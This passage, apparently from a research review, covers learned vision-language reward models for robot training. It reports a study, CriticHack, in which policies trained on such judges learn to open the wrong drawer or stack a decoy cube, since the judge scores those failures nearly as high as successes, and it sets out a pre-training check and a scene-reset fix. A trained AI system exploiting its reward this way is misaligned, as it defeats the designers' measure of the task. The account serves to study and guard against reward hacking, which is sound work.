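| GPT-6.1 Sol, four images | 92.8% | 79.1% |

The extra training added 7 points on the familiar robot, but in unfamiliar settings the original model did slightly better. Even on the familiar robot, RoboJev scored lower than the two GPT models on two tasks absent from its robot training (92.5% versus 96.3%), although the GPT models used fewer images.

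RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable, differing from the observed success rates by about 3 percentage points on average on the familiar robot and about 15 elsewhere, often because they were too low. A cut-off chosen on one robot can therefore be much stricter on another. Chen has not yet used the model as a training reward.

### A stricter threshold

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, choose the cut-off deliberately. They improve a robot policy with attempts that a video-generating network imagines. A vision-language model watches each imagined attempt and answers whether it succeeded, and the policy learns to imitate the accepted ones. The rule is

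reward = 1 if P("yes") > α, and 0 otherwise

Guo and colleagues report that a suitable α substantially reduces false positives. A strict rule does little harm in their setting, because the network can generate 500 simulated attempts for each kind of task. If 100 of them succeed and the rule accepts only 60, the policy still has 60 good examples to copy, whereas every false positive gives it a failure to copy. Missed successes do more harm when a policy learns by trial and error on a real robot, because it has few good attempts and the missed ones earn no reward.

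A threshold removes only the false positives that score lower than real successes. It also needs testing on the kind of video it will be used for. Wan and colleagues cite an experiment with another robot system in which one judge's accuracy differed by eight points between generated videos and recordings of the same tasks.

### From accuracy to training results

Lee and colleagues found good evidence that accuracy on recordings predicts how well a reward will train a policy. They took versions of a reward model from different stages of its training, measured each version's error on held-out recordings, and used each to train policies on three simulated tasks. More accurate versions produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

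RoboRewardBench contains 2,831 episodes, each with a human-checked grade from 1 to 5. RoboReward's 8B version was off by 0.67 of a grade on average, the lowest error of 22 models. Of the general-purpose models, all from 2025, GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 by 0.91. Errors varied widely between robots, and on one two-armed robot RoboReward was off by 1.39 grades.

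Part of RoboReward's lead reflects how the benchmark was made. The model trained partly on artificial failures, created by changing instructions or shortening videos, and much of the benchmark contains failures of the same kind. This training helped the smaller RoboReward model recognise artificial failures but made no real difference to its judgement of natural ones. The model's overall error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 without this training, while its error on natural failures was 0.80 without it and 0.81 with it.

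The rewards' ranking on the benchmark held up on a physical robot. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials:

| Reward used in training | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |

The experiments measured only success, so they could not show whether the remaining failures had changed. They therefore don't establish that it is enough for a designer to pick the most accurate model and watch the success rate.

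### Training that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack*, from October 2026, measured the failures as well. In its main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The simulator's exact state determines the outcome, so the reward model doesn't affect the measurement.

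The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers trained copies of it on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts per training run, and tested each result from the same 512 starting conditions. The changes are in percentage points:

| Training reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
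| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Task completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The rise of 1.6 in the last row is within the margin of error. The first and last rows have the same initial policy, algorithm and number of attempts, so the difference comes from the reward. Both outcomes rose in all five training runs on Robometer.

These figures exclude attempts in which the arm opened both drawers, because those count as successes. With them included, training on Robometer raised the share of attempts in which the upper drawer moved more than 20 mm by 15.7 points, and training on completion raised it by 5.0 points.

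Robometer's published recipe creates another problem by ending an episode once the model's success probability passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, the probability passed this threshold in 89% of the failures where the arm opened the wrong drawer, but in only 73% of the successes.

The effect carried over to a physical robot. The researchers ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row:

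| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With so few trials, the 14-point gap in wrong-object failures could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement with either reward.

### How an accurate model hides the error

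Robometer also does well on the usual accuracy measure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Its AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was 0.850, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

The 424 failures in that set consisted of 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against the other failures, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

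(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Most failures were easy to recognise because the arm achieved little, and these failures made up 83% of the average. Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the average would still have been about 0.76.

*CriticHack* also tested what Robometer had missed by changing the instruction to name the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the instruction to open a drawer, but not which drawer was named.

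### Why both outcomes grow

The policy learned to open the wrong drawer more often even though Robometer scored those attempts slightly below successes, at 0.61 on average against 0.64. The explanation in *CriticHack* starts from a common form of training that rewards high scores and penalises changes to the policy. Let p₀(τ) be the probability of a rollout τ under the initial policy, p(τ) its probability after training and r(τ) its reward. Training maximises

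Σ p(τ) · r(τ) − β · Σ p(τ) · log(p(τ)/p₀(τ))

The second sum is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β is the weight of the penalty. The probabilities have to add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another cannot help, so the derivative with respect to p(τ) must be the same for every rollout:

r(τ) − β · log(p(τ)/p₀(τ)) − β = constant

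Solving for p(τ) gives

p(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy under the penalty therefore keeps the initial policy's rollouts and multiplies the share of each by a factor that depends only on its reward.

Suppose a policy starts with 20% successes, 15% wrong-object failures and 65% other failures, every rollout with the same outcome earns the same reward, and β is 0.25:

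| Outcome | Initial share | Reward r | exp(r/0.25) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.7 | 16.4 | 3.29 | 46% |
| Wrong object | 15% | 0.7 | 16.4 | 2.47 | 34% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.45 | 20% |

Success and wrong-object failures both more than double, while the other failures become less common. When β is large, so that the policy changes only slightly, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all rollouts. That average is only 0.375 here because most of the data consists of clumsy attempts with low rewards. A wrong-object failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than a success.

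How far training goes decides what happens next. These are the final shares of successes and wrong-object failures for three possible rewards, with successes still earning 0.7:

| Reward for a wrong-object failure | β = 0.25 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 56% and 19% | 100% and 0% |
| 0.70 | 46% and 34% | 57% and 43% |
| 0.75 | 42% and 39% | 10% and 90% |

In the first row, wrong-object failures rise from 15% to 19% under a strong penalty and vanish under a weak one. In the last row, a reward only 0.05 too high makes the success rate rise at first and then collapse. *CriticHack* reports such a collapse in experiments where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of behaviour. With one of the two training algorithms, success on the drawer task fell in both runs as wrong-object failures came to dominate.

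### A check before training

Since the formula depends only on the initial policy's rollouts, a designer can apply it before training:

1. Run the initial policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

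On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt. But in *CriticHack*'s second task, the robot has to put a red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chooses a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly replaces stacking the target. Wrong-object failures on this task therefore have to be compared with successes.

Before training, the researchers predicted whether wrong stacks would become more common in each of three cube arrangements. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when they were made with the cube from one of the two positions. With the decoy in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, so they predicted an increase. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. One of the other two arrangements was identical except that the two cubes had swapped places. The researchers predicted no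 increase in either, and the share of wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

The check was right in all nine studies that used full training, and the researchers made seven of those predictions in advance. In the drawer experiments with 24 fixed patterns, the margin by which wrong-object failures scored above the average attempt had a correlation of 0.80 with how much these failures later increased. The usual accuracy measure, the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures, had a correlation of 0.10 with that increase.

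This evidence can be reconciled with that of Lee and colleagues, whose accuracy measure predicted training results well. They predicted how often the policy would succeed, while *CriticHack* predicts how it will fail. In the drawer task, RoboReward-8B raised the success rate, as its accuracy would suggest, but it also gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score of 0.95.

The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video. But the designer has to think of the categories first, and someone who labels attempts only as successes or failures will not learn that one kind of failure scores well. The formula also cannot predict an outcome that the initial policy never produces, because it multiplies the outcome's initial frequency, which is zero. Real training can produce new behaviour that a check at the start misses. Repeating the check on attempts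 from partly trained policies would cover some of it.

### Putting the other drawer back

*CriticHack* also offers a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the program copies the final scene and the earlier moments that the reward model will evaluate. In these copies, it moves every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, then renders the images again and gives them to the same reward model. If the arm opened the upper drawer and the instruction didn't name that drawer, the new images show it closed, and the attempt looks like one that achieved nothing.

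The repair lowered Robometer's average score for wrong-drawer attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as with the simulator's completion signal. On the physical robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done the most harm, wrong stacks no longer occurred and success rose from 19% to 82%.

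Simpler fixes did not work. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved also denied it to many successful attempts, because these often nudged the neighbouring drawers. Redrawing the images without putting anything back made no difference. A stronger penalty on changing the policy only slowed the increase in wrong-object failures.

A designer with some labelled data can also correct a learned reward's score directly. Multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a small success classifier, trained on 384 labelled attempts, raised a policy's success rate from 23% to about 39%, compared with 31% using Robometer alone.

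Putting objects back requires a simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also hides side effects. If the arm knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer, the new images show the vase upright, so the reward model cannot penalise the accident. This fix suits tasks in which moving other objects is useless but harmless. If moving them does damage, the designer needs a separate penalty computed from the original scene.

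### Does a cheaper judgement mean a less credible one?

Wan and colleagues propose, as a general rule, that the more available ways of judging a robot are less credible. They call a judgement more *available* if it costs less, arrives earlier or can be repeated more often, and more *credible* if a high score is more informative about the task. They reach this conclusion by comparing the four groups of methods in their survey: people, written rules, learned models, and signals that a robot's own policy produces, such as its uncertainty.

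The benchmark results support this best where the same model gives both a single verdict at the end of an attempt and a running score during it. The verdict is often good enough to choose between attempts, while the running score is available earlier and more often but misses most setbacks. The robot experiments of Lee and colleagues also support this, since policies trained on a person's judgement did better than policies trained on either model's.

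Other results fit the rule less well. In *CriticHack*, the simulator's completion signal was the most credible reward and also took the least computation. Wan and colleagues allow for this by saying that rule-based rewards take little computation once the program has access to the true state, which a real robot lacks. Among learned models, the small RoboReward-8B had a lower error than much larger general-purpose models and trained better policies than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Its credibility came from 45,000 graded training examples, and the work of producing them isn't counted in the computation per judgement. The rule is a fair summary of what methods tend to offer, but a designer can sometimes get better judgements for the same running computation by collecting labels or building a simulator beforehand.

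How much credibility is enough depends on the use. If a model only sorts recordings that already exist, its occasional errors average out. If a policy trains on the model's score, or the score decides whether a robot may act, one region of wrong scores can be enough to ruin the result, because the policy may find it. Wan and colleagues therefore propose nine measurements, the last three for scores that a policy trains against or that control a running robot:

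| Measurement | What to report |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | The count behind every success rate |
| Errors by type | False positives and false negatives separately |
| Source of the attempts | A human operator, a script or the policy under test |
| Agreement with people | Also how often two people agree with each other |
| Calibration | The gap between the score and the observed success rate |
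| Transfer | The extra error on a robot absent from training |
| Gain that transfers | The improvement according to judges not used in training, divided by the improvement in the training reward |
| Error over training | The model's error on attempts from the first and the last policy |
| False positives under search | Failures that a deliberate search finds and the model accepts |

When their literature search ended in July 2026, Wan and colleagues knew of no robotics study that had measured how far a policy can train against a learned judge before the judge's score stops tracking the task. *CriticHack* now provides such measurements for two tasks, and they reveal a weakness in one of the nine proposals. In the drawer task, training raised Robometer's average score by 0.137 and the true success rate by 0.102. With the simulator as the outside judge, about three-quarters of the gain transferred,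 which looks good even though wrong-object failures had nearly doubled. A panel of other learned models could be even more misleading, because RoboReward-8B makes the same mistake about drawers as Robometer and would have helped to confirm the gain. To expose the problem, the designer would have to count false positives separately for each kind of failure, on attempts from both the first policy and the last.
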